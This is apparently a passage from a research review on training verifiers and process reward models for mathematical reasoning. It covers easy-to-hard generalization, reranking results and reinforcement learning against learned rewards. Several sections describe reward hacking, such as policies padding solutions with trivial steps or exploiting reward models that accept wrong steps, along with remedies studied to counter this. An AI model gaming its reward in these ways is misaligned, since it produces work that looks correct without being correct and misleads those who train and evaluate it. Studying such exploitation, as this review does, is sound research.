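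The base model also limits what a verifier can do. With 256 solutions to each 2025 AIME problem, Heimdall raised accuracy from 70% with majority voting to 83.3%. At least one solution was right for 93.3% of the problems. Heimdall missed three of these problems, each with only one right solution among the 256. All three involve spatial reasoning, which Shi and Jin say the base model is not very good at.

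*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a related limit in 15 general models with no special training as verifiers. As problems got harder, the models accepted a smaller share of the correct solutions, while their ability to reject wrong solutions showed no clear trend. The Llemma PRM showed the same pattern on ProcessBench. Since this pattern also appears in models that never trained on verification labels, training on labels from easy problems can't be its only cause. A verifier that works out each step itself will tend to reject a correct step when it gets that step wrong, which happens more often on hard problems.

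## Comparisons with verifiers that were also trained on hard problems

Suppose majority voting solves 40% of a set of hard problems and an evaluator trained only on easy problems raises this to 45%. The evaluator helps, but measuring the effect of leaving hard problems out of its training requires a comparison with an evaluator trained on all levels. If that evaluator also reached 45%, leaving them out made no difference, but if it reached 60%, leaving them out gave up three quarters of the possible gain.

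Sun and colleagues published no reranking comparison with verifiers that were also trained on hard problems, so it is unclear whether hard labels would have increased their 34B OPRM's gain of about 6 points slightly or substantially.

### Measuring how much is lost

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, defined a measure for this kind of comparison. They tested models on hard questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard questions and with no training at all. Their measure, the supervision gap recovered, is the gain from easy training divided by the gain from hard training. For evaluators, majority voting can serve as the baseline:

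share recovered = (easy-trained evaluator − majority voting) / (hard-trained evaluator − majority voting),

where each term is an accuracy on hard problems. The example above gives 100% in the first case and 25% in the second.

Hase and colleagues usually found shares between 70% and 100%. In one test, the easy problems were GSM8K problems with two or three steps, and the hard ones had six to eleven. They suspect that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, whatever the difficulty of the question. But their models answered the questions themselves, so the result may not hold for models that judge solutions.

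Later evidence on models that answer questions is less favourable. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rated the difficulty of questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them. They split each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. When the difference in difficulty was large, training sometimes left a model worse than before. They also found that human measures of difficulty often poorly predict difficulty for models. On MATH, for example, the number of reasoning steps in a solution had almost no correlation with difficulty for models.

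Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models to pick the better of two responses. They measured generalization by dividing a model's accuracy on a new kind of task by the accuracy of a model tuned on that task. A 30B model tuned on easy pattern puzzles picked the right response 75% of the time on much harder ones, where guessing would give 50%. However, a reward model tuned on Python programming scored 84% on US history questions, partly because these models tend to prefer whichever response is more probable as text. A reward model can therefore seem to generalize well without having learned to judge correctness.

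### Geometry verifiers with and without hard problems

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) reports the comparison that is missing for MATH. Its problems come from FormalGeo7K, a collection of geometry problems with annotated solutions. The generator receives the problem and a list of the facts given in the text or diagram, then writes a derivation and a numerical answer. A problem counts as easy if its annotated solution has one step, medium if two or three, and hard if four or more.

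The verifier is a 7B Qwen2.5 model that reads one solution and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer is correct. Its score is the probability of "Yes", so it needs no scalar head. It is an ORM because its training labels depend only on the final answer. The generator writes 16 solutions per problem. Yue and Qu then adjust the scores, in most cases by squaring them so that confident verdicts count for more, and use them as weights in a vote.

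The table shows the results for one generator's solutions to 386 easy and medium problems and 184 hard ones. The last row is pass@16.

| Method | Easy and medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 67.36 | 42.93 |
| Verifier trained on easy and medium problems | 70.98 | 46.20 |
| Verifier trained on all three levels | 69.78 | 53.44 |
| At least one of 16 solutions correct | 88.60 | 79.35 |

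On the hard problems, the verifier that trained on easy and medium problems gains 3.27 points over majority voting, and the one that trained on all three levels gains 10.51. The share recovered is

3.27 / 10.51 ≈ 31%.

The first verifier transfers to hard problems less well than its gains over majority voting suggest. It gains 3.27 points on the hard problems and 3.62 points on the easy and medium problems it was trained for, but reranking has more room to help on the hard ones. Majority voting is 36 points below pass@16 on the hard problems, compared with 21 points on the others. The verifier closes only 9% of that gap on the hard problems, compared with 17% on the easy and medium ones. The verifier with hard training data closes 29% of the gap on the hard problems.

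The same caution applies to weighted voting's larger advantage on the harder MATH problems, where majority voting may also have left more to gain.

### How far to trust the 31%

The estimate depends on very few problems. The verifier trained without hard problems solves 85 of the 184 hard problems, while majority voting solves 79. The verifier trained on all levels solves 97, 99 and 99 in three training runs with different random seeds, and all three results are significantly better than majority voting. The verifier without hard training data was trained only once, and one more solved problem would raise the estimated share by about 5 points. Much of its net gain of six problems could be due to luck, so the true share could easily be a tenth or a half.

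The two verifiers also saw different amounts of data. Yue and Qu added solutions to hard problems to the easy and medium set, giving a mixed set of 31,701 solutions to 1,656 easy and medium problems and 1,682 hard ones. Some of the improvement could come from having more examples of any kind. But a verifier trained only on hard problems does about as well on the hard test as one trained on the mixed set, so the hard examples seem to matter more than the total number.

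Geometry may also differ from the algebra and number theory in MATH. Defining difficulty by length should favour transfer if hard problems only require more of the same familiar steps, but longer geometry proofs may also use theorems that seldom appear in short ones. The training labels could matter too, because Yue and Qu used neither step labels nor written checks, which might both transfer better than a single verdict on the answer.

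The 31% share would also change if the hard labels were unreliable. A program labelled all of these solutions using known answers, so the verifier also trained on hard problems had clean labels at every level. People make more mistakes when they label hard problems themselves, and Hase and colleagues found that easy data can then be the better choice. The 31% therefore compares easy labels with clean hard labels, which may not be available.

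### Larger verifiers

Yue and Qu also used 32B models to judge the same solutions to the 184 hard problems.

| Verifier | Weighted voting (%) |
|---|---|
| 7B, trained on easy and medium problems | 46.20 |
| 32B, no verifier training | 47.28 |
| 7B, trained on all levels | 53.44 |
| 32B, trained on all levels | 57.61 |

The untrained 32B judge solved two more problems than the 7B verifier trained on easy and medium problems. Calibrating the judge's scores on separate problems gained one more, and giving it a few worked examples lost two. Training the 32B model on all levels helped far more, adding about 10 points. With the same training data, the 32B verifier scored about 4 points higher than the 7B verifier, although the 32B result is the average of only two runs.

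This suggests that a bigger base model still needs relevant labels. But nobody trained the 32B model on easy and medium problems alone, which would be the most useful test. It probably has more geometry knowledge from pretraining, so it might recover much more than 31%.

### When the hard problems change

Training on hard problems doesn't guarantee good results on other hard problems. Yue and Qu collected another 441 problems with at least four steps. A specialised geometry solver had failed on 406 of them, though it had solved all 184 problems in the earlier hard set. On average, the new problems have more given facts than the earlier ones, but their annotated solutions are only half a step longer.

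On this set, 24.2% of the 7B generator's individual attempts are right, and at least one of 16 attempts is right for 68.9% of the problems (pass@16). Majority voting reaches 33.6%, and weighted voting with the verifier trained on all levels reaches 38.0%. The verifier closes about an eighth of the gap between majority voting and pass@16, compared with more than a quarter on the earlier hard set. These solutions came from a different version of the generator, so the change in problems may not be the only cause of the difference.

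Going from 8 to 16 sampled solutions per problem improves weighted voting by only 0.1 points, even though the share of problems with at least one right answer rises from 60.3% to 68.9%. The next table groups the problems by how many of the 16 solutions are right.

| Right solutions among 16 | Majority voting (%) | Best-of-16 (%) | Weighted voting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 26.6 | 13.5 |
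| 3 or more | 69.9 | 67.7 | 75.6 |

For about 136 of the 441 problems, the pool contains a right answer that weighted voting misses. In roughly 85 of these, the right answer appears only once or twice. When it appears once, weighted voting does worse than picking a solution at random, which would succeed 6.25% of the time. Best-of-16 does better because it needs only one high score, but it still misses most of these answers.

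Weighted voting was usually safer on MATH, but its reliance on repeated answers is a weakness here. Averaged over all 441 problems, it still beats best-of-16 by only 1.5 points.

Yue and Qu trained a verifier on 300 of the new problems. With a loss that ranks the solutions to each problem against each other, accuracy on 81 held-out problems rose from 39.5% to 44.4%, a gain of four problems. But the retrained verifier lost more than 9 points on the earlier hard set. Adding more of the old training data reduced this drop but didn't eliminate it.

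### Right answers from faulty derivations

All of these accuracies are based only on final answers. To check the reasoning as well, Yue and Qu took 195 of the new problems for which the generator had produced a right answer. For each problem, they looked at the complete solutions with the most common form of the right answer and picked the one that the verifier scored highest. They then used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to find steps that the given facts didn't support, without giving it the correct answer or the verifier's score.

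GPT-5.4 found that only 12 of the 195 solutions had a supported derivation. It rejected 181 and was uncertain about two. Usually, the generator had assumed a relation without proving it, such as two lines being parallel, or used a theorem without establishing its conditions.

Human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.4's verdict on all 20 solutions they checked, including the 12 it judged supported. About 12% of the rejections involved details that the written facts didn't fully settle, such as the order of points on a circle. Even if GPT-5.4 was wrong about all of those, most of the right answers would still have faulty derivations. Because these solutions were selected, 12 in 195 isn't an estimate for everything the generator writes.

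Outcome labels mark all 195 audited solutions as correct. If the training solutions have faults like those found in the audit, a verifier trained on them may learn which answers to hard geometry problems are likely to be right without learning to check a derivation. Its lead over the easy-trained verifier would then be larger than its advantage in judging mathematics.

### Training a verifier on problems the generator rarely solves

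If hard problems have known solutions, a model can use those solutions to produce better feedback than a right-or-wrong label. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, start from the observation that a model often can't find the flaw in its own solution but can find it when shown a correct one. They use two copies of Qwen3-8B. One sees the reference solution and writes a verdict with an explanation of any mistake. The other sees only the problem and the attempted solution, and learns to give the same feedback:

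loss = L(difference from the informed copy) + λ × L(wrong verdicts).

The second term comes from reinforcement learning and rewards correct verdicts on the final answer. The learner writes its own feedback during training, and the first term moves its predictions towards those of the informed copy. Training the learner to imitate feedback the informed copy had already written brought no improvement.

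The training problems are those Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts, including some it never solved. At test time, the verifier no longer sees a reference solution. The generator writes a solution, and the verifier either accepts it or explains what is wrong so that the generator can try again, for up to 20 rounds. In the table, the hardest problems are those the 8B generator had never solved.

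| System | Mathematics, hardest (%) | Mathematics, hard (%) | Science, hardest (%) | Science, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B generator with trained verifier | 5.5 | 27.4 | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| 32B generator without a verifier | 2.7 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 25.1 |

The 32B model gets only one attempt, so the comparison favours the 8B system. An untrained 8B verifier used in the same loop is a fairer baseline. It reaches 20.6% on the hard mathematics problems, and 2.1% and 11.4% on the two science sets. Rewarding correct verdicts without the informed feedback helps only slightly in mathematics.

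Training also improved the verifier's explanations. When Wu and Raghunathan replaced every verdict with the true one, results on the hard mathematics problems were still 3.2 points higher with the trained verifier's feedback than with the untrained one's. A smaller trained verifier, with 4B parameters, brought the 8B generator to 26.4% on those problems, only a point less than the 8B verifier did.

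Wu and Raghunathan show how much a verifier can gain from training on hard problems that its generator almost never solves. They didn't train a verifier on easy problems, so their results don't give another estimate of the share recovered. Their method doesn't need people to judge the feedback, but someone must already have solved the training problems.

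## Reinforcement learning against easy-trained reward models

Reinforcement learning trains the generator, usually called the policy in this setting, on the evaluator's scores so that a single attempt is more likely to be right. This is a harder test for an evaluator than reranking, because the policy gets feedback on many thousands of solutions and can learn to exploit the evaluator's mistakes.

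Sun and colleagues trained their 7B generators with three algorithms and tested them on MATH500 with greedy decoding. They used plain PRMs as evaluators, not the OPRMs that had done best in reranking, so that the PRM800K and MetaMath experiments would be comparable.

### The three training algorithms

The simplest algorithm is ReST-EM, a form of self-training. The policy generates 32 solutions to each question, and a program keeps up to 10 that reach the right final answer. The policy then trains on these the same way it trained on the original example solutions. Sun and colleagues stopped after two rounds because results got worse in the third. ReST-EM doesn't use the PRM or learn from wrong solutions.

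Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of solutions to the same question, one better and one worse. If π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to solution y, and π₀(y) is the probability before this round of training, the loss is

DPO loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(better)/π₀(better)) − log(π(worse)/π₀(worse))]),

where σ turns any number into a probability, as in the pairwise loss for reward models. The loss falls as the policy makes the better solution more likely relative to the worse one. In the iterative version, the policy writes 8 new solutions to each question after every round, and these supply up to three new pairs per question. Sun and colleagues ran at most five rounds, with β set to 0.1.

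Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gives the policy more frequent feedback. The policy writes a batch of 512 solutions, receives a reward for them and is adjusted before it writes the next batch. Over 500 batches, that makes 256,000 solutions. PPO tries to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting policy),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the policy's probabilities have changed. The second term discourages the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. β was 0.01 with PRM800K and 0.002 with MetaMath.

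PPO also uses a value model, which predicts the reward that an unfinished solution will earn. If a solution turns out better than predicted, the policy becomes more likely to produce it. Sun and colleagues initialized the value model from their reward model. If they did this even in the runs that used no PRM rewards, those runs also benefited somewhat from the PRM.

### Rewards for easy and hard questions

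On an easy question, the policy receives a final-answer reward of 1 or 0. Runs that use the PRM add its score, which is between 0 and 1. Hard questions are used without their answers, so the PRM's score is the only reward for them.

The PRM therefore matters much more on hard questions. Suppose it scores a right solution 0.5 and a wrong one 0.7. On an easy question, the right solution still gets the higher reward, 1.5 against 0.7. On a hard question, the wrong solution gets the higher reward, so training makes the model more likely to produce it.

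The table shows overall accuracy on MATH500. "Answers" means the questions for which the program could check the final answer.

| Algorithm | Questions | Answers | PRM | PRM800K (%) | MetaMath (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | – | 19.8 | 28.8 |
| ReST-EM | Easy | Easy | No | 22.4 | 31.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Easy | Easy | Yes | 26.4 | 34.0 |
| Iterative DPO | All | Easy | Yes | – | 29.2 |
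| PPO | Easy | Easy | No | 27.4 | 32.2 |
| PPO | All | Easy | Yes | 29.4 | 34.0 |
| PPO | All | All | No | 25.6 | 31.2 |

The MetaMath starting policy scores 28.8% here, but Sun and colleagues report 30.0% elsewhere for the easy-trained MetaMath generator. The best result is a gain of 5.2 points over the lower figure and 4 points over the higher one.

### How much the PRM contributes

Most of the improvement comes from checking answers to easy questions. With PRM800K, PPO gains 7.6 points from these checks alone and another 2.0 from adding the PRM and the hard questions. With MetaMath, the gains are 3.4 and 1.8 points.

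Those last gains are ten and nine problems out of 500. The standard error of a score near 30% on 500 problems is about 2 points. Comparing two policies on the same problems can be more precise, but if they disagreed on 100 of them, the standard error of the difference would still be 2 points. Both gains are in the expected direction, but neither is convincing by itself.

The comparison also adds the hard questions and the PRM's scores together, so it can't separate their effects. A PPO run with the PRM on easy questions only would do that. DPO on MetaMath comes closest to this test, with an accuracy of 34.0% without the hard questions and 29.2% with them. In that experiment, the PRM was useful alongside known answers, but there is no sign that its scores on hard questions helped.

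The two PPO runs on all questions give better evidence for the PRM. The run with the PRM and only the easy answers scores higher than the run with every answer and no PRM, by 3.8 points with PRM800K and 2.8 with MetaMath. A policy that solves few hard problems rarely earns a final-answer reward on them, but the PRM can still score some failed attempts higher than others.

However, the run with answers to every question is a poor upper bound, because it does worse than PPO on easy questions alone. One likely reason is that about half of the policy's attempts go to hard questions, on which it rarely earns any reward. PPO on hard questions alone, also with their answers, reaches only 21.0% with PRM800K.

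The difficulty of the training questions seems to matter less for stronger policies. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.5B Qwen model on sets of 2,000 MATH problems from a single level. It scored 72.4% on MATH500 after training on level 3 and 73.7% after level 5. These runs used known answers throughout, but they suggest that training on hard questions doesn't harm a policy that often solves them.

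The reward model may not need step labels for this purpose. In Sun and colleagues' MetaMath DPO experiment, accuracy was 31.2% with an ORM and 34.0% with the PRM, which they consider similar. Uesato and colleagues had also found little difference between the two kinds of reward model in reinforcement learning on GSM8K.

### The comparison with Math-Shepherd

Sun and colleagues point out that their best result, 34.0%, is higher than the previous best from reinforcement learning, 33.0% in *Math-Shepherd*, whose reward model learned from problems of all difficulty levels. But the *Math-Shepherd* experiment started from Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model, instead of Llemma, and tested the policy on all 5,000 MATH test problems, not just MATH500.

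A one-point lead amounts to five problems on MATH500, about half the standard error, so the two results are best treated as equal. The gains are also similar, with Mistral-7B rising from 28.6% to 33.0% and Llemma from 28.8% to 34.0%. It is encouraging that a system trained with easy labels can perform about as well as one trained on labels from every level. Because the base models differ, it is impossible to tell whether hard labels would have helped Llemma.

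### Hard answers in the choice of checkpoint

Sun and colleagues saved several checkpoints of each policy during training and tested the one that was most accurate on 500 validation problems from all five difficulty levels. Slightly more than half of these problems should be hard, so the answers to roughly 270 hard problems influenced which checkpoints appear in the results.

Validation on hard problems teaches the policy very little mathematics, since the answers are only used to choose between a few finished checkpoints. But it shows when to stop training. If a policy starts to exploit the PRM, its reward on hard questions keeps rising while its accuracy falls, and a developer without hard answers would have no such check. Validation on easy problems might not reveal the exploitation, because the final-answer reward still favors correct answers on easy questions.

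All of the algorithms had the same help, so the comparisons between them are still fair, although the help most benefits those that deteriorate late in training. Repeating the choice with only the easy half of the validation set would show how much the help mattered.

### The rule for choosing DPO pairs

There is also a puzzle in the DPO experiments. Sun and colleagues state that they add the PRM's score to the final-answer reward and form a pair only if the totals differ by more than 1.0. Suppose the PRM gives p(right) to a solution with the right answer and p(wrong) to one with a wrong answer. On an easy question, the condition is

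1 + p(right) − p(wrong) > 1,

which simplifies to p(right) > p(wrong). The pair is used only when the PRM agrees with the final answer about which solution is better. This is a sensible filter, because it removes cases such as a right answer reached through faulty steps.

On a hard question, both totals are PRM scores between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1.0. Hard questions therefore never produce a pair under the stated rule, so DPO on all questions should train on the same kind of data as DPO on easy questions. The two runs still differ by 4.8 points, or 24 problems. Either the researchers used a different threshold for hard questions, or the gap has another cause, such as random variation between runs. The drop from 34.0% to 29.2% is thus weak evidence that the PRM's judgements of hard questions are harmful.

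### How a policy can exploit a reward model

For any reward r, the policy that maximises PPO's objective has a simple form. It gives each solution a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(r / β).

With β at 0.01, if one solution scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. Training stops long before the policy gets that far, but the formula shows why small errors in the reward matter, since a wrong solution only has to score slightly higher than the right one to be strongly favored.

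Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, show that accepting wrong solutions does more harm than rejecting right ones. They consider best-of-n with an evaluator that only accepts or rejects. Suppose a share p of the solutions is right, and the evaluator accepts all of these plus a share α of the wrong ones. As the number of solutions grows, accuracy approaches

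p / (p + (1 − p) × α).

If 12% of the solutions are correct and the evaluator accepts 30% of the incorrect ones, the limit is about 31%. An evaluator that rejects some correct solutions but never accepts an incorrect one would approach 100%, but more slowly. The 31% limit also holds for the ideal policy above when β is close to zero, because that policy keeps only accepted solutions and doesn't change their relative probabilities.

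Existing PRMs often accept wrong steps, which is the more harmful mistake. On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgements, the Qwen team's 7B PRM accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues think this is partly because most training steps are correct, so a model trained with cross-entropy learns to accept too readily. They retrained the PRM to rank a correct step above an incorrect one that follows the same earlier steps. They also used later steps from the same solution as wrong examples, since a step can be true and still come too early. The retrained PRM accepted 47.1% of the wrong steps, but it rejected 12.7% of the correct ones, up from 4.3%.

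A 1.5B policy trained by reinforcement learning with the new PRM scored 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% with the old one. The gain on MATH500 was smaller, from 14.2% to 15.8%, and scores on OlympiadBench were slightly worse with the new PRM. The published comparison omits the untrained policy, so it doesn't show whether training with either PRM improved performance.

### Many small steps

A policy can also exploit how step scores are combined into a reward. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a solution with five steps at 0.9 scores 4.5, and adding five trivial steps at 0.98 raises this to 9.4. The average also rises, from 0.90 to 0.94. Trivial steps can't raise the minimum or the product, although using the product encourages the policy to write too few steps. Cheng, Li and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Math-7B, basing the credit for each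 step on the minimum.

One pair of solutions from Sun and colleagues looks like this kind of exploitation. The question asks for the surface area, in square inches, of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. Each side is 12 inches, so the answer is 6 × 144 = 864. Before PPO, the PRM800K policy wrote four full sentences and answered 6, because it never converted feet to inches. After PPO, it wrote seven short lines, five of them starting with "So", and again answered 6. Nearly every line is acceptable if the unit is feet, so a PRM that scores one line at a time has few errors to penalize.

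A single example can't settle the question, though, and shorter steps may also help a weak model avoid mistakes. Sun and colleagues print the pair to show how much PPO changed the policy's style, and they suggest that this large change explains why PPO works so well with PRM800K. In a MetaMath example they chose as a good illustration, the trained policy does correct a real error. The problem requires finding a constant k from 15 = k/√24. The starting policy divides where it should multiply and ends with 6.25, while the trained one gets k = 15√24 and reaches the right answer, 600. The average number of steps and the PRM's average score for wrong solutions during training would be better evidence of exploitation than either example.

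A small experiment on GSM8K shows that step rewards can lengthen solutions even when the checks are exact. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5B Qwen model with rewards from a program, rather than a learned PRM, that compares each calculation with a reference solution. The reward was the share of matching steps, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

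| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Logically valid solutions (%) | Average difference from reference length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.8 | 40 | 3.6 |
| Steps only | 63.7 | 22 | 6.5 |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1 | 60 | 3.5 |

Rewarding only the steps gave the highest accuracy but also the longest and least coherent solutions. Adding a small reward for the final answer mostly fixed the length and coherence problems, with little loss of accuracy. The last two columns cover only 45 questions, so 22% and 40% are about 10 and 18 solutions. Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that the steps-only policy produced more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference, but their measurements show the opposite.

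### Remedies that depend on known answers

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues measured the effect of using a learned PRM's scores directly in the reward, alongside the final answer. They used GRPO, which replaces PPO's value model with a comparison between several solutions to the same question. GRPO makes a solution more likely if its reward is above the group's average.

In the training data, wrong solutions received an average PRM score of about 0.56. For example, one problem asks for the maximum of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The policy assumed all four were equal and answered 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The rest of the argument is tidy, and the PRM gave the solution 0.736.

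The PROGRS method subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions in the group from each wrong solution's score. The average here was 0.643, so the solution kept a bonus of only 0.093. The PRM bonuses for wrong solutions then average zero, but more promising wrong solutions still score higher than less promising ones.

| Training of the 1.5B policy, 8 solutions per question | MATH500 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
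|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 68.4 | 31.3 |
| Final answers and unadjusted PRM scores | 67.8 | 30.8 |
| PROGRS | 74.9 | 35.1 |

On these two tests, the PRM helped only after a simple correction to its scores. The uncorrected scores did help on some other tests. On problems from the 2023 AMC, an American high-school competition, they raised accuracy from 48.8% to 54.0%, while PROGRS reached 59.0%. But the correction needs the final answer to separate right solutions from wrong ones, so in the easy-to-hard setting it could be applied to the easy questions but not to the hard ones, where the PRM's errors matter most. A version that subtracts the average of all the solutions did much worse than PROGRS, at 63.8% against 74.1% with four solutions per question.

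Another remedy is to keep retraining the PRM as the policy changes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) introduced PRIME, which updates the PRM during reinforcement learning with the policy's own solutions and labels for whether their final answers are right. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME improved results on several reasoning tests by an average of 15.1% over the fine-tuned model. Updating the PRM gives the policy less time to exploit any particular weakness, but this method again works only on questions with known answers.

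DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, avoided the problem in 2025 by training DeepSeek-R1 to reason without learned reward models. Its researchers wrote, as Agnihotri and Kapoor note, that a policy tends to exploit a learned reward model in large-scale training, and that retraining the reward model takes extra resources and complicates the process. They also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge reliably whether a step is correct, though they still considered PRMs useful for reranking. DeepSeek instead checked answers with fixed rules. This worked because the training questions had known answers, so the method doesn't help with questions that nobody can mark.

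### A calibrated reward without reference answers

A 2026 study by Agnihotri and Kapoor is the strongest recent evidence that a learned reward can replace known answers. Both work at FuturixAI, which built the study's reward model. The model is based on Qwen3.8-27B and has about 26 billion parameters. Given a problem and a solution, it outputs a probability that the final answer is correct, without writing out a check of the solution.

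They ask the question with the two options in both orders and average the results, because language models often favour one position. They then adjust the probability p so that it matches how often such answers are right:

reward = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b).

The constants a = 1.036 and b = −0.556 come from 1,024 labelled answers that four other models gave to MATH problems. With these values, an original probability of 0.50 becomes a reward of 0.36. The constants stay fixed while the policy trains.

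The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO for 100 steps on 5,584 MATH problems from levels 3 to 5. Only the reward differed between runs. One run used random rewards because earlier research had found that some Qwen models improve even with those.

| Reward | MATH500 (%) | Average solution length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | 837 |
| Random | 72.8 | 863 |
| Qwen3.8-27B as an ordinary judge | 75.5 | 856 |
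| Calibrated reward model | 76.8 | 1,056 |
| Known answers | 76.9 | 1,049 |

Training with the calibrated reward worked as well as training with the known answers. Its lead over the ordinary judge is within the noise, so most of the benefit may come from having a large, capable model as the judge. Solutions grew longer by the same amount with the calibrated reward as with the known answers, so the added length isn't evidence of exploitation. Agnihotri and Kapoor also found that the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's actual accuracy throughout the 100 training steps, which gave no sign of exploitation in that period.

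With the calibrated reward, accuracy rose by 2.6 points on levels 1 to 3 and by 6.5 points on levels 4 and 5. Agnihotri and Kapoor say the gain grows with difficulty, though the starting policy already solved 88% of the easier problems, which left less room to improve. With random rewards, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on the easier levels and rose by 2.6 on the harder ones. The calibrated reward's gain over the random-reward run was therefore about 4 points on both.

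The learned reward was less reliable on problems that the policy usually fails. A second experiment used only the 1,758 training problems that the policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. It added partial credit based on how far a solution gets before its first error. After 50 steps, the policy scored 74.1% on MATH500 with the learned reward and 75.3% with the known answers. That gap isn't statistically significant, but the learned reward also led to lower accuracy on the training problems, at 19.6% against 23.0%.

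On these problems, the reward model gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. The adjustment had been fitted to answers that were right 36% of the time, so it left the estimates too high for a set with fewer right answers. GRPO cancels out any error that raises every score in a group equally, so the small gap between the rewards for right and wrong solutions is a bigger problem. Right solutions received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, whereas checking against the known answers gives 1 and 0. Some of the 0.41 is the intended partial credit, but the reward model also identified only 65% of the right answers.

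The policy still showed no sign of having learned to exploit the reward. The share of wrong answers that the reward model marked as correct stayed at 9 to 10% throughout, and the solutions didn't get longer. The best result on these problems, 75.7%, came from combining the known answers with the reward model's partial credit for failed attempts, but it was not significantly better than using the known answers alone.

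The study doesn't test training on easy labels. Its reward model learned to make general decisions, not specifically to judge easy mathematics, and the answers used for calibration covered MATH problems of mixed difficulty. The reward model is also about fifteen times the size of the policy, and the study did only one training run for each kind of reward. An evaluator calibrated only on easy problems would probably be more overconfident on hard ones, because even more of the answers in its calibration set would be right. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on only about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but the easy-to-hard setting rules out such labels.

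## How much of the gain reaches the hardest levels

The reinforcement learning scores so far cover all of MATH500, which has 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. Sun and colleagues also report each run's accuracy on the two groups separately. The table shows those percentages as the number of problems solved in one greedy attempt. In every row, the easy and hard counts add up to the published overall score.

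| Algorithm | Questions | Answers | PRM | PRM800K, easy | PRM800K, hard | MetaMath, easy | MetaMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | – | 67 | 32 | 105 | 39 |
| ReST-EM | Easy | Easy | No | 79 | 33 | 120 | 38 |
| ReST-EM | Hard | Hard | No | 76 | 21 | – | – |
| ReST-EM | All | All | No | 85 | 23 | – | – |
| Iterative DPO | Easy | Easy | Yes | 100 | 32 | 128 | 42 |
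| Iterative DPO | All | Easy | Yes | – | – | 118 | 28 |
| Iterative DPO | All | All | Yes | 91 | 30 | 114 | 32 |
| PPO | Easy | Easy | No | 100 | 37 | 121 | 40 |
| PPO | Hard | Hard | No | 81 | 24 | – | – |
| PPO | All | Easy | Yes | 108 | 39 | 128 | 42 |
| PPO | All | All | No | 100 | 28 | 121 | 35 |

With MetaMath, the policy trained by PPO with the PRM solves 26 more problems than the starting policy, 23 easy and 3 hard. With PRM800K, it solves 48 more, 41 easy and 7 hard. Hard problems make up 52% of the test but only 12% of the gain with MetaMath and 15% with PRM800K. The best policy still fails on 220 of the 262 hard problems.

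The PRM accounts for even fewer of the added hard problems. PPO on easy questions with only their answers solves 37 and 40 hard problems. Adding the PRM and the hard questions raises each count by two, to 39 and 42.

The MetaMath starting policy has two published scores, 28.8% and 30.0%, but the choice between them doesn't affect the gain on hard problems. Both scores include 39 hard problems solved, and only the number of easy problems solved differs (105 or 111).

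### How certain the counts are

A count of 42 out of 262 hard problems has a standard error of about six problems. As with the overall scores, comparing two policies on the same problems can be more precise.

Even so, a gain of three problems can't be statistically significant. In the most favourable case, PPO solves three new hard problems and loses none. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. For a gain of two problems, both changes would go the same way half the time.

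The net gain of seven hard problems with PRM800K could be statistically significant, but only if PPO lost almost none of the hard problems that the starting policy solved. If PPO gained eight and lost one, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If it gained ten and lost three, the chance would be about 9%.

Agnihotri and Kapoor gave their policy four attempts at each MATH500 problem and counted which ones it solved at least once. After training with random rewards, the policy solved 25 problems that it had failed before and failed 22 that it had solved. Evaluating one checkpoint a second time gave a score of 73.90% instead of 74.85%, a difference of about five problems.

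The gains on easy problems are much less likely to be due to chance. If the results on 60 easy problems changed between the MetaMath starting policy and PPO with the PRM, the gain would be 23 problems with a standard error of about 8. These estimates do not account for variation between training runs, which could only be measured by repeating the runs.

### Runs that had the answers to hard problems

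Missing labels do not seem to have been the main obstacle. Seven runs in the table used the true answers to hard questions, and all seven solved fewer hard problems than their starting policy, by between 2 and 11. Of the six runs that used only easy questions, four solved more hard problems than the starting policy, one solved the same number and one solved one fewer.

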